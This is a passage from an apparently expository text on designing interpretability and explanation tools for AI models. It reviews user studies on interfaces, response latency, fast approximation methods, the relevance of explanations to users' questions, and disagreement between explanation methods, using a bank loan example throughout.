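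In the main trial, Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 61 participants with no formal background in AI to use either PatchLens (32 people) or Transformer Explainer (29 people), an interactive guide to the architecture of language models. Everyone then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text. The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. The comparison is inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. This range is compatible with a sizeable advantage for Transformer Explainer, but with only a very small one for PatchLens.

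The gap may have causes other than what the tools taught. One question relied on the term "weights", which appears in Transformer Explainer but not in the guided part of PatchLens, and dropping that question reduced the gap to 0.91. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in learning about AI at the start. Although the PatchLens group scored lower, the two groups rated their own understanding about equally, at 3.45 out of 5 for PatchLens and 3.30 for Transformer Explainer.

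The groups differed much more in what they tried. In the PatchLens group, 21 of 32 participants wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the Transformer Explainer group. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but using the two tools also required different things. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and each unit of its tutorial suggests that users try a prompt of their own, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example already on the screen.

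Many of the new prompts followed a pattern from the tutorial. In one unit's prompt, the user claims to have named a favourite colour earlier and leaves the model to fill it in. The model can't know the colour, because it sees only the prompt. One participant rewrote this prompt to be about pets. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that whether learners explore depends less on what a tool lets them do than on which kinds of questions it has shown them how to ask. The trial can't separate the tutorial's effect from the interface's, but the suggestion is plausible and easy to act on, because a builder can provide a few reusable question forms without changing anything else in the tool.

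PatchLens participants also reported lower mental demand than Transformer Explainer participants, with a median of 7 out of 10 against 8 (p = 0.009). PatchLens had a mean usability score of 59.1. Both tools scored below the benchmark of 68, and the trial didn't establish a difference between their usability scores. In written comments, about a third of the PatchLens group described trouble finding or performing an action, compared with a tenth of the Transformer Explainer group. One PatchLens participant spent a long time dragging cells and concluded, "I don't think I got it to work". Complaints about jargon and assumed knowledge were more common with Transformer Explainer (45% against about 10%).

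That participant's trouble matters because neither the quiz nor the count of prompts measured whether people could set up a patch to answer a question. The trial is good evidence that non-experts will write their own prompts when a tool encourages it, but much weaker evidence that they can design a patching experiment.

### What each route costs

Dragging is one of four common ways to get from a question to an operation.

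| Route | How the user asks | What she still has to work out | What limits her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code library | Writes a program | All five choices, and the names of the model's parts | Her programming skill and time |
| No-code platform | Picks from menus | Which method and case fit her question | The methods on the menu |
| Direct manipulation | Drags, stretches or selects something on the screen | What change would test her idea | The changes the designer built in |
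| Ordinary language | Types a question | Whether the tool ran the operation she meant | The operations behind the text box |

**Code libraries** allow the widest range of experiments, but much of the user's effort goes into details unrelated to her question. NNsight is a Python library for reading and changing a model's internal states. It runs the original model code from Hugging Face, the main public source of open models, so it preserves the model's exact behaviour. However, the names of model components then vary from model to model, as Dumas (2025) explains in *nnterp*. For example, the layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in Llama. An older library, TransformerLens, uses consistent names because its developers rewrite each architecture by hand, which takes work and can introduce small differences from the original model.

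Code can also fail without any warning. After an update to Hugging Face's software, some models' layers returned their states directly instead of inside a tuple, a list-like container. Code that took the tuple's first item would now take only the first example's states. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. His library, nnterp, adds uniform names to NNsight and runs tests whenever it loads a model, including one that checks whether interventions affect the output. He says these tests caught the problem on the first day.

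Researchers who combine several libraries also have to translate names and convert one library's results into a form the next can use. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that chains steps such as recording, patching and evaluation into a pipeline. Before running each step, Murano checks that the step's declared inputs exist, but this check can't detect a badly chosen pair of prompts. The core of one intervention took 10 statements in Murano and 14 in NNsight, but Bayat Makou and colleagues say that such counts don't measure usability, and they didn't test users' speed or errors.

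**No-code platforms** let users choose operations from menus instead of writing a program. *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) added three methods to DashAI, a platform for training models without programming. One method shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the model performs, another plots the prediction as one feature varies, and the third is a version of SHAP that works on any model. Ten novices and ten experts tried them. All 20 were able to generate and analyse the shuffling result, 90% did so for the plot and 80% for SHAP, which also required them to work with a specific case.

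These success rates are high, but the tasks told participants which method to use. The study therefore tested whether people could operate the menus, but not whether they could choose the right method for a question of their own. The experts were more critical than the novices of how complete and detailed the explanations were. A menu of three methods is easy to search, but a user whose question requires a different method will need another tool.

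**Direct manipulation** works best when the things on the screen match the user's own concepts. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh et al., 2021) presents an interface for a model that sorts heartbeats into four types. Its four edits, developed with a cardiologist, are amplify, dampen, stretch and compress. A doctor can apply them to all or part of a beat and watch the result change, instead of editing nearly 190 measurements one by one. The interface shows the result as the 50 training examples that the model treats as most similar, and their types.

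Eleven physicians and three medical students used this display of similar examples with and without the editor, as well as a display that highlighted important parts of the beat. When the model was wrong, they agreed with it 73% of the time with highlights, 48% with similar examples, and 50% with similar examples and the editor. The similar examples seem to have helped, but there is no sign that adding the editor reduced mistaken agreement. The sample was small and everyone used the editor last, so a modest effect is still possible.

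Ten participants used the editor to test specific ideas. One physician thought the model had classed a beat as ventricular, a type of abnormal beat, because it was narrow. The physician predicted that stretching the beat would make the model class it as normal, saw this happen, and became more confident in the model's classification. But the test showed only that width affected the model's output, not that narrowness is a good reason for the classification. Another physician in the study said that the main spike of a ventricular beat should be broad. Some participants, especially the students, couldn't think of anything to test, so the editor's convenience didn't help them.

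Users of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) must find a relevant feature before they can manipulate it. Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, has 26 layers, and the SAE for each has 16,384 features, more than 400,000 in all. In *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the user types a concept, and the system compares it with the features' labels to suggest a layer and candidate features. In one example, a user who searched for "plant" found a promising feature in layer 4. The feature also responded strongly to a text in which "plant" meant a factory. The user then turned the feature up while the model continued a sentence about a garden, and the continuation became more focused on plants.

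The search in ConceptViz depends on labels that another language model wrote, so a wrong label can make it miss the right feature. Users can test a feature on new text and see its effect on the output. This helps them notice when a feature does less than its label suggests, but it doesn't help them find features that the search missed. Twelve computer science students who tried ConceptViz gave its parts and workflow average ratings between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5. Li and colleagues didn't compare it with another tool, and they reported only ratings and comments, which are weak evidence of whether users found the right features.

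**Ordinary language** removes the most steps and has the best comparative evidence of the four. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a language model translates a typed question into a small programming language. The system runs the resulting operations, such as selecting a group of patients or ranking features, and fills in a template with the results. By the researchers' own check, it can express 30 of the 31 questions they took from Liao and colleagues' question bank.

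Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular point-and-click dashboard. Forty-five healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning used each tool to answer five questions about a model that predicts diabetes. The accuracy figures cover only the questions participants completed.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions completed | 74.7% | 86.2% |
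| Healthcare workers: accuracy | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group: questions completed | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: accuracy | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 158.8 seconds | 76.3 seconds |

Nearly half of the mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions about the most important features for a single prediction. To answer them, participants had to open the right tab, select the right patient and rank the features. People familiar with machine learning also got lost in these steps. Even so, compared with 73% of the healthcare workers, only 54% of the machine-learning group said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future. One said they would almost always rather look at the data than get an answer within seconds.

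The study gave participants their questions, and some were already close to operations, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for data point 49. It therefore shows that conversation can make execution easier, but not that it helps people with vague questions. Counting only exact matches with the correct operations, the best version translated 77% of questions correctly for the diabetes data and 64% for a credit dataset. Today's language models would probably do much better, but a mistranslated question can still get a fluent answer, and the user may not notice that it answers a different question.

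TalkToModel also chooses the explanation method for the user. It adds small random changes to the features that each method ranks highest, and picks the method whose top features move the prediction most. This is a sensible way to compare rankings, but it doesn't check whether a feature counted for or against the applicant. It therefore couldn't have helped the bank's analyst decide whether +2 or −4 was the answer to her question. TalkToModel also has no operation for choosing the background group.

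Builders of such systems should have them restate what they ran. TalkToModel does this in part. Its answer to a question about patients over 30 begins by naming that group. If an answer also named the background group, the analyst could see whether the system had compared the applicant with all applicants or only those the bank approved, and ask again if it had picked the wrong group.

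## How long the user waits for an answer

Asking again is practical only if answers arrive quickly. An analyst who finds that the system used the wrong comparison group needs new SHAP scores, and may then want scores for a single district. How long she waits each time depends mostly on how many times the tool has to run the model.

### Where the time goes

SHAP's scores are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a total among contributors. To calculate them exactly, the tool needs a prediction for every subset of the features, with the applicant's values for the features in the subset and background values for the rest. Each feature is either in or out, so a model with 20 features has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. If each prediction takes a millisecond (an illustrative speed, like the others in these calculations), the calculation takes about 17 minutes. Every extra feature doubles the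 time, so 30 features would take about 12 days.

Tools therefore often use a sample of the subsets. With 2,000 subsets the analyst waits 2 seconds, but her scores contain random error, so a second run would give slightly different ones. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes 8,000 subsets and 8 seconds, and cutting it to a tenth takes 200,000 subsets and more than three minutes. How much precision she needs depends on her question. If the error is around 0.02 per score, a score of −0.15 for debt-to-income ratio is clearly the largest, but −0.04 for income and −0.02 for postcode could change order on the next run.

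The background group also affects the wait. A tool that compares the applicant with a single reference case needs only one model run per subset. If it averages over 100 background applicants, it needs 100 runs per subset, and the 2-second estimate takes 200 seconds. Builders can shorten the wait by grouping columns. No computer could go through every subset of the bank's 300 postcode columns, but if the tool treats them as one feature, the calculation becomes manageable and the analyst gets the single bar for postcode that she wanted.

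Activation patching needs fewer runs, but each run takes longer. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, so patching every layer at ten token positions takes 800 runs, or 400 seconds at half a second each. Doing this for 20 pairs of prompts would take more than two hours.

### The 0.1, 1 and 10 second limits

The usual guidance on response times gives three limits. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen popularized them in 1993, drawing on a 1968 paper by Robert Miller. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) summarizes them as limits on immediacy, continuity of thought and attention. The last two columns of the table show how many consecutive model runs fit within each limit at the speeds assumed above.

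| Response time | What it is a limit of | Runs of the loan model (1 ms) | Runs of a large language model (0.5 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | The feeling that the result is instantaneous | 100 | 0 |
| 1 second | An uninterrupted train of thought | 1,000 | 2 |
| 10 seconds | Attention to the task | 10,000 | 20 |

According to Nielsen's site UX Tigers, users feel that they caused an outcome if it appears within 0.1 seconds. A slider that changes an applicant's debt and redraws the prediction should stay under this limit, and it easily can, since each position needs only one run of the loan model. A full patching sweep takes 40 times as long as the 10-second limit. The tool's builder should assume that the user will do something else while it runs, and should save the settings with the result so that she can tell later what she asked for.

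The limits are rules of thumb. A contributor to the Web Performance Calendar, a collection of articles on website speed, doubted the science behind them and reviewed the research, but kept finding the same two sources, Miller and Nielsen. Another article there cites a 2017 experiment on mouse-based interaction in which the shortest delay people noticed ranged from 34 to 137 milliseconds, with a mean of 65. So some people notice a delay of 0.1 seconds, though that limit is about the right order of magnitude.

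### Waiting between steps

The limits describe how a wait feels, but a tool builder also needs to know whether waiting makes users find out less. Liu and Heer (2014), in *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*, tested this with 16 people experienced in analysing data. Each participant explored two datasets, one of 4.5 million check-ins on a location-sharing service and one of 140 million flight records, for up to 30 minutes per dataset. For one dataset, Liu and Heer secretly added half a second to every operation that queried the data. Highlighting a bar to see the matching data in the other charts, for example, took 520 milliseconds instead of 20. They had first tried adding a full second, but pilot participants found the system unusable. Participants said aloud whatever they noticed, and the researchers sorted these remarks into types.

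With the delay, people made fewer observations, generalizations and hypotheses per minute, and they looked at less of the data. They spent about as long on each dataset and asked about as many questions, so they probably hadn't lost interest. The drop was mainly in findings that drew on several linked charts, which required the most interaction. Participants who had the delay in their first session also did worse in their second, which had no delay.

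The study has two limitations. Liu and Heer counted findings without grading their quality, so some of the findings lost to the delay may have been worthless. The delayed system also discarded some actions when users moved faster than it could respond, so participants got less feedback and got it later.

Still, asking users whether a tool is fast enough won't reveal the damage, because six of the 16 participants noticed no difference in speed and 15 thought that the delay hadn't influenced them. Participants also shifted towards adjusting the colour scale, which Liu and Heer hadn't delayed. Similarly, if the scores for one applicant appear at once but a comparison across the loan book takes ten minutes, the bank's analyst could easily end up looking at many single applicants, although her question was about the whole loan book.

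Battle (2017), in a thesis on visual exploration of large datasets, also found that delay harmed users' analysis strategies, and that users who already knew the subject were more susceptible. Data scientists and domain experts usually know their subject, so their experience may not protect them from this harm.

Tan and colleagues got a different result with a chatbot. They randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of each answer from GPT-4o. Participants did three writing tasks or three advice tasks, such as improving a slogan or a reply to a friend. The length of the wait did not significantly affect how many prompts they sent, how often they edited them or how often they copied the answers.

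This doesn't contradict Liu and Heer. Participants sent between five and six prompts on average across all three tasks, so the 20-second group waited less than two minutes longer in total than the 2-second group, in a study that took about 25 minutes. Someone exploring a chart may make that many requests in a few seconds. By the classic limits, even the shortest wait in the study, 2 seconds, was long enough to interrupt a user's train of thought.

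The wait changed what participants thought of the answers. On a seven-point scale, they rated the answers' thoughtfulness 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also rated the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19). The same model wrote the answers in every group and the software only delayed showing them, so the extra seconds can't have improved the answers. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

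Slow responses can also lower trust. In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) found this effect for predictions from algorithms but not for those from humans. They explain it by people's belief that prediction is easy for algorithms, so that visible effort is no sign of quality. A user may well take a chatbot's pause for deliberation and a SHAP chart's pause for a fault. In both cases she is judging quality by a delay that may only reflect how busy the server is. Testers should therefore keep response times equal when they compare users' ratings of two tools.

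### Waiting before a decision

Other experiments have found that a wait can improve people's judgement. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave its reasons, but it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its advice immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, click a button to see it, or make their own choice first and then revise it. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs "cognitive forcing" because they are meant to make people think.

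| | Advice shown at once | Forced to wait, ask or choose first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed it on which ingredient to remove | 64% | 48% | – |
| AI wrong: picked the correct ingredient to remove | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| All questions: picked the correct ingredient to remove | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Blind agreement clearly fell when people were forced to think, though people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Across all questions, the forced groups did no better than those who saw the advice at once. Whether forcing people to think is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to accept a bad suggestion than to reject a good one. The study also can't isolate the effect of waiting, because the three designs didn't differ significantly from one another and the figures above pool them.

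People also tended to trust and like the AI less in the conditions where they caught more of its mistakes. A builder who chooses between designs by satisfaction scores could therefore pick the one that leads users to agree with the AI more often when it is wrong.

Park, Barber and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of waiting alone in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (2019). They argue that a fast response suits a word processor but may not suit an algorithm that advises on parole. Park's master's thesis, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), reports experiments in which people made simple visual judgements with an algorithm's advice. When the advice came more slowly, participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they used the time to think about the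 task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

These results are compatible with Liu and Heer's because the two tasks differ in what people can do while they wait. Buçinca's participants already had the photograph and could work out an answer before the advice arrived. Seeing the advice first would have given them a reason not to. Someone exploring data can't form her next question until she sees the last result, so she has little to think about during a delay and may forget what she was thinking.

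Delays between steps can also improve people's planning, as in two experiments by O'Hara and Payne that Liu and Heer describe. People solving a sliding-tile puzzle planned more, and needed fewer moves, when each move required typing a command instead of pressing a key. A four-second pause after each move also made them work out more of the solution in their heads. But these people could predict exactly what a tile would do, whereas a researcher can't work out in her head what patching layer 20 will do to a model's answer, so she has to run the experiment. A slow tool may encourage her to choose her prompts more carefully, which is a benefit, but she misses what she would have learned from the runs she skipped.

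None of these experiments varied the response time of an interpretability tool. The evidence for fast tools comes from data visualization, and the evidence for deliberate delay comes from experiments on decision aids, some of which used rather artificial tasks. Together they suggest that an interpretability tool should compute quickly and that any pause should be deliberate and come when the user is making a decision. The bank's analyst should get her charts as fast as possible. A loan officer could be required to record her own view before accepting or overruling a recommendation, which would give her time to think without making her wait for the tool.

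If a designer wants a plain pause, a short one may be enough. In *Pause before action*, a wait of 1 or 2.5 seconds improved the accuracy of people's judgements, while their sense of conflict grew over time. Long waits caused by slow computation are a poor substitute, because users may do something else during them. In Tan's study, only five of the 140 people who noticed a delay described using it productively, for example to plan the next prompt.

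### Ways to shorten the wait, and what they cost

The best remedy, where it exists, is an algorithm that exploits the structure of the model. TreeSHAP does this for models made of decision trees, which are common for data such as loan applications. It works through the branches of each tree and tracks what proportion of the feature subsets would lead down each one, which gives an exact result without running the model on every subset. The work grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the trees' depth. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, this is roughly 100 × 32 × 5² = 80,000 steps, while running all the subsets of 20 features through the same trees would take about 500 million.

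TreeSHAP doesn't work on neural networks. Its fastest version takes its averages from the training cases that went down each branch, so the analyst can't choose a comparison group, such as approved applicants. Another version accepts a comparison group, but takes longer the larger the group is.

FastSHAP moves most of the wait to before the user arrives. A developer trains a second neural network to estimate the first model's Shapley values, and a single run of this network then produces all the scores for one applicant. This helps most with questions about many cases. Sampled scores for 200,000 loan applications would take more than four and a half days at 2 seconds each, while the trained network would need just over three minutes at a millisecond each, plus the training time.

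The user gets a faster answer, but nobody has checked its accuracy for the case on the screen. The estimates may be poor for applicants unlike those in the training data, and the developer has to retrain the explainer whenever the bank updates its model. FastSHAP can adjust its scores so that they add up to the right total, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual scores are correct. A builder who uses such an explainer should regularly compare some of its scores with those from a slower, more accurate method.

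Attribution patching is a similar shortcut for activation patching. It uses the model's gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an internal state changed slightly, to estimate the effects of all 800 patches from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. The estimates are accurate only if the effect grows in proportion to the size of the change, which is often not the case. A sensible compromise is to use them to choose the 20 most promising locations and then run the actual patches there, which takes 10 seconds at the assumed speed but may miss some important locations.

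Precomputed results are the fastest to retrieve. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for looking inside AI models, holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata, and users can search over 50 million features and other directions in models' internal states. Someone who opens a feature's page sees the texts that activate it most without running a model over a large collection of text. But precomputed results are limited to the analyses and models that somebody chose in advance. Neuronpedia covers openly available models such as Gemma, Qwen and Llama, so a company that has fine-tuned its own model won't find it there. For a user's own text, Neuronpedia has to run the model live.

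A tool can also guess the next request and start on it early. The University of Washington's *CSE442 Scalability* (2025), a set of lecture slides on visualization, lists this remedy as "prefetching". After the analyst opens one district, the dashboard could start on the neighbouring ones. Wrong guesses waste computing time and can delay her next request if the machine is still working on them.

When an accurate answer takes time, the tool can show a rough one first and refine it. The analyst could see SHAP scores with wide error bars after half a second and watch the error bars narrow. Liu and Heer cite a study suggesting that analysts can make confident decisions from approximate bar charts with error bars. However, she may stop as soon as the chart shows what she wants to see. If she hopes to release the model, for example, she may stop while postcode's bar happens to be short. The tool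 could reduce this risk by letting her set the required precision beforehand and marking the result as provisional until it reaches that precision.

Better software can shorten the wait without changing the method. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026), a blog post announcing the open-source library interp-engine, compares the library with Hugging Face's Transformers on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large open model. Interp-engine ran Jacobian Lens, a method for reading a model's internal states, about seven times faster and produced the same outputs. At that ratio, the 400-second patching sweep would take just under a minute, still well over 10 seconds.

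Lin, who created Neuronpedia and built interp-engine to run it, also claims more than 40 times the throughput for the same model. Throughput is the total work a system completes per second, often across many requests at once, so this figure doesn't mean that one user waits a fortieth as long. Both figures are Lin's own. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes applying core interpretability techniques to Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, in one overnight run. An overnight run is impressive for preparing a tool, but far too slow for a user waiting for an answer.

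Many users couldn't run such models on their own machines. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes of memory just to load. Shared remote models, which PatchLens also relies on, solve this problem, but each user's wait then depends on the other users' requests. If ten researchers submit 400-second sweeps to one machine that handles them in turn, the last one gets her result after about 67 minutes. Providers can limit each user's requests, and Lin says that interp-engine's speed has allowed Neuronpedia to raise its limits. The provider also decides which models to host. A bank may not be allowed to send its applicants' data to an outside server.

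## Whether the output answers the user's question

An answer is useless, however quickly it arrives, if it would have been the same whatever the truth was. The bank's chart had this problem because it had no bar for postcode. A designer can catch this kind of failure by checking the design before anyone builds the tool.

### A test for relevance

Write down the answers that the user's question could have. For each answer, imagine a model that makes it true, and work out what the tool would display for that model. If two answers lead to the same display, the tool can't help the user choose between them. (The action test, by contrast, asks whether the user would act differently after a different answer. A question can pass that test and still get an irrelevant output.)

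In terms of probability, an output is evidence for answer A over answer B to the extent that this ratio exceeds 1:

P(output, if A is true) / P(output, if B is true)

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant and she asks what she should change. The bank sends her a ranked list of 20 SHAP scores, one per feature. The answer to her question could be to pay back one loan, to pay back two, or that nothing in her power would get her approved. She has three loans, and her score is 0.10 short of approval. Suppose this happens at two banks, and that at each a third of applicants have one loan, a third two and a third three. The banks' GAMs differ only in the curve for loans and in a constant that gives her the same total score at both.

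| Number of loans | Bank A's curve | Bank B's curve |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 0 | −0.30 |
| Three | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| Average over all applicants | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| SHAP value for three loans | −0.15 − (−0.05) = −0.10 | −0.30 − (−0.20) = −0.10 |

In a GAM, a feature's SHAP value is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height. Both banks' curves give the applicant the same SHAP values, so the banks send her the same list, with −0.10 for loans. Paying back one loan would be enough at Bank A, but at Bank B it would gain her nothing and she would have to pay back two. The list doesn't show this difference, so it doesn't answer her question.

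She can't safely ignore the features with low scores either. If her income is exactly average and the curve for income is a straight line, income gets a score of zero, even though a higher income might well get her the loan. And the feature at the top of the list may be one she can't change, such as her age.

A sentence such as "with two loans instead of three, you would have been approved" passes the test, because Bank B would have to send a different sentence. The tool must also be able to report that no change she could make would be enough for approval. The list of scores is relevant to a different question, why she scored below the average applicant, which a data scientist may want to answer.

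### An association where the user asked for a cause

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), a checklist for assessing explanation methods, sorts explanations into associations, contrasts and causal mechanisms. Sokol and Flach note that most explanations of machine-learning models aren't causal, and they want tools to make this clear to users, who will otherwise be tempted to interpret the explanations causally.

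Suppose a dashboard shows that a model refuses 70% of applicants with three loans and 30% of the rest. A refused applicant asks whether her loans caused the refusal. The model may use the number of loans, or it may ignore loans and use income, since people with low incomes tend to have more loans. The percentages could be the same in both cases, so she can't tell from them whether her loans caused the refusal. Running her application again with fewer loans and everything else unchanged would answer her question, because her score would change only if the model uses the number of loans.

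That still shows only what caused the model's decision. As in the hospital project, a change that alters the prediction may not affect the actual outcome.

Users are likely to notice when an explanation lacks a cause, at least in everyday settings. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. One of his main conclusions is that people find a statistical generalization unsatisfying as an explanation unless it comes with an underlying cause. Tools that read a language model's internal activations are especially likely to give unsatisfying explanations of this kind, because their outputs almost never include a cause.

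### More than the question needs

A list of 20 scores also takes longer to read than one sentence. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much different kinds of complexity slow readers down. They wrote sets of if-then rules and presented them as the reasoning of a system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out a recommendation from the rules, check a given recommendation against them, or decide whether it would still be right if one fact changed.

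Each extra line of rules added about one second to the reading time. Each newly defined concept added about six, so five concepts took over 20 seconds longer than one. Repeating terms made little difference. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept was written out in full than when it was defined under a name and then referred to by that name, though Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. An earlier report on the research, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), describes the same preference for one complicated line over several simple ones. So defining a new term to shorten an explanation may well make it slower to read.

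None of these kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people took the time they needed. The selection of participants may also have contributed. The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because they excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. This probably removed many of the people who would have struggled with complicated rules. The result is therefore weak evidence that complexity wouldn't reduce the accuracy of a loan officer with a queue of applications, who may not spend the extra 20 seconds.

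Extra information can also make people's judgements worse. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights and predictions or only its predictions. The predictions were nearly identical in every version.

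People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without its weights, although following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. The experiments included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because it added $350,000 per bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who didn't see them.

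Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm from seeing the weights to information overload. In their last experiment, they warned participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the harm essentially disappeared. This fits their account but doesn't prove it. All the participants in that experiment had the two-feature model, and two weights are not much information. The warning also asked people to consider the unusual layout, so it may have worked as an instruction.

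The relevance test explains at least why the weights didn't help. They are the same for every apartment, so by themselves they can't show which apartment the model got wrong, whereas the warning appeared only for unusual ones. The weights also did harm, which suggests that they drew attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, where people estimated every price before they saw the model, the weights did no detectable harm.

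Shortening an explanation has its own risks. In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) tested very short explanations on a simulated smartwatch. Forty-four participants watched videos of daily activities, imagined they were wearing the camera, and accepted or dismissed an AI assistant's suggestions for what to do next on a device. The explanation was either ordinary text or four brief items with icons, which gave the wearer's presumed goal, activity, object and location.

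Participants decided 2.7 seconds faster with the four items than with the text, and found the items less effort to read. They tended to be less satisfied with the items, however, and 23 had trouble understanding the icons or how they were connected. They still accepted about seven percentage points more of the suggestions with the items than with the text or with no explanation. This may not be an improvement, because the system had low confidence in half of the suggestions and the study didn't measure whether people accepted the right ones. Wang and colleagues warn that participants' trust may have been superficial.

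### The contrast the user has in mind

A short output can still lack the comparison the user cares about. Miller concludes that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of some alternative, which he calls the foil. They also don't expect a complete list of causes. People who explain things to each other pick one or two causes and adapt the explanation to what they think the listener believes.

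The same refusal may need different explanations, depending on what the user is comparing it with. An applicant with three loans may want to know why the bank refused her but approved her neighbour, who has the same income and only one loan. The explanation is then her number of loans. Or she may want to know why the bank refused her this year but approved her last year, when she had the same three loans and a higher salary. In that case, the explanation is her lower salary. A chart that compares her with the average applicant would be the same in both cases, so it can't answer both questions and may answer neither.

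Once the user has entered her foil, the tool still has to select causes, and people follow specific conventions when they do this. Sokol and Flach note that if paying back any one of three loans would be enough, people find it most natural to name the latest. Someone explaining a fatal crash will mention a sudden lane change but not that the car was driving at 75 miles per hour on a highway. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) takes that example from psychology, along with three criteria people use to select causes: relevance to the task, abnormality, and whether someone could have changed the cause.

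Lai and colleagues built a system whose explanations prioritize the features a user is likely to consider relevant. People first indicate which features they consider relevant in a small sample of cases, and a second model learns from their answers to predict what the user would consider relevant in a new case. In two experiments, with 118 and 161 people, participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI. The selective explanations reduced reliance on the AI when it was wrong, and participants felt they understood the AI better. In the first experiment, participants provided their own input, which made the AI seem more useful to them but increased their workload. In the second, the input came from a panel of similar users.

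A possible reason for the drop in reliance is that wrong predictions often rest on words that a reader would consider irrelevant. When the display de-emphasizes these words, the reader notices that little support for the prediction remains. This would work only where users already know what should matter. Most people can tell which words matter in a film review, but a credit applicant may have no idea which features a credit model should use.

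### Conflicting answers from two methods

Users who consult more than one method may get incompatible answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against the denial in another.

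Krishna and colleagues then measured how often six popular methods disagreed. Their simplest measure compares the most important features in two explanations:

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

If two top-five lists share three features, their agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. How high that is depends on how many features the dataset has. The researchers' dataset on criminal defendants has seven features, so any two top-five lists share at least three, and the agreement between two random lists would average 5/7, or about 0.71. Their credit dataset has 20 features, like the applicant's list, and two random top-five lists would average only 0.25.

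Stricter measures also require the features to have the same rank or sign. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP shared about 95% of their top regions. Disagreement is therefore common but far from universal, so a builder should measure it on the model and data they are using.

To see how people deal with conflicts, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners five pairs of explanations each. Participants judged that the two mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of their responses. When they chose between explanations, they gave three main kinds of reason:

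- The method had a better theory behind it or was more recent (33%).
- The explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are the usual methods for data in tables (23%).

Fourteen participants said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of these used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and only two mentioned measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary heuristics or didn't know what to do, comes from this small group. Still, none of the three common reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Intuition is an especially bad guide for someone checking whether a model behaves strangely, because she will tend to discard the explanation that shows it does.

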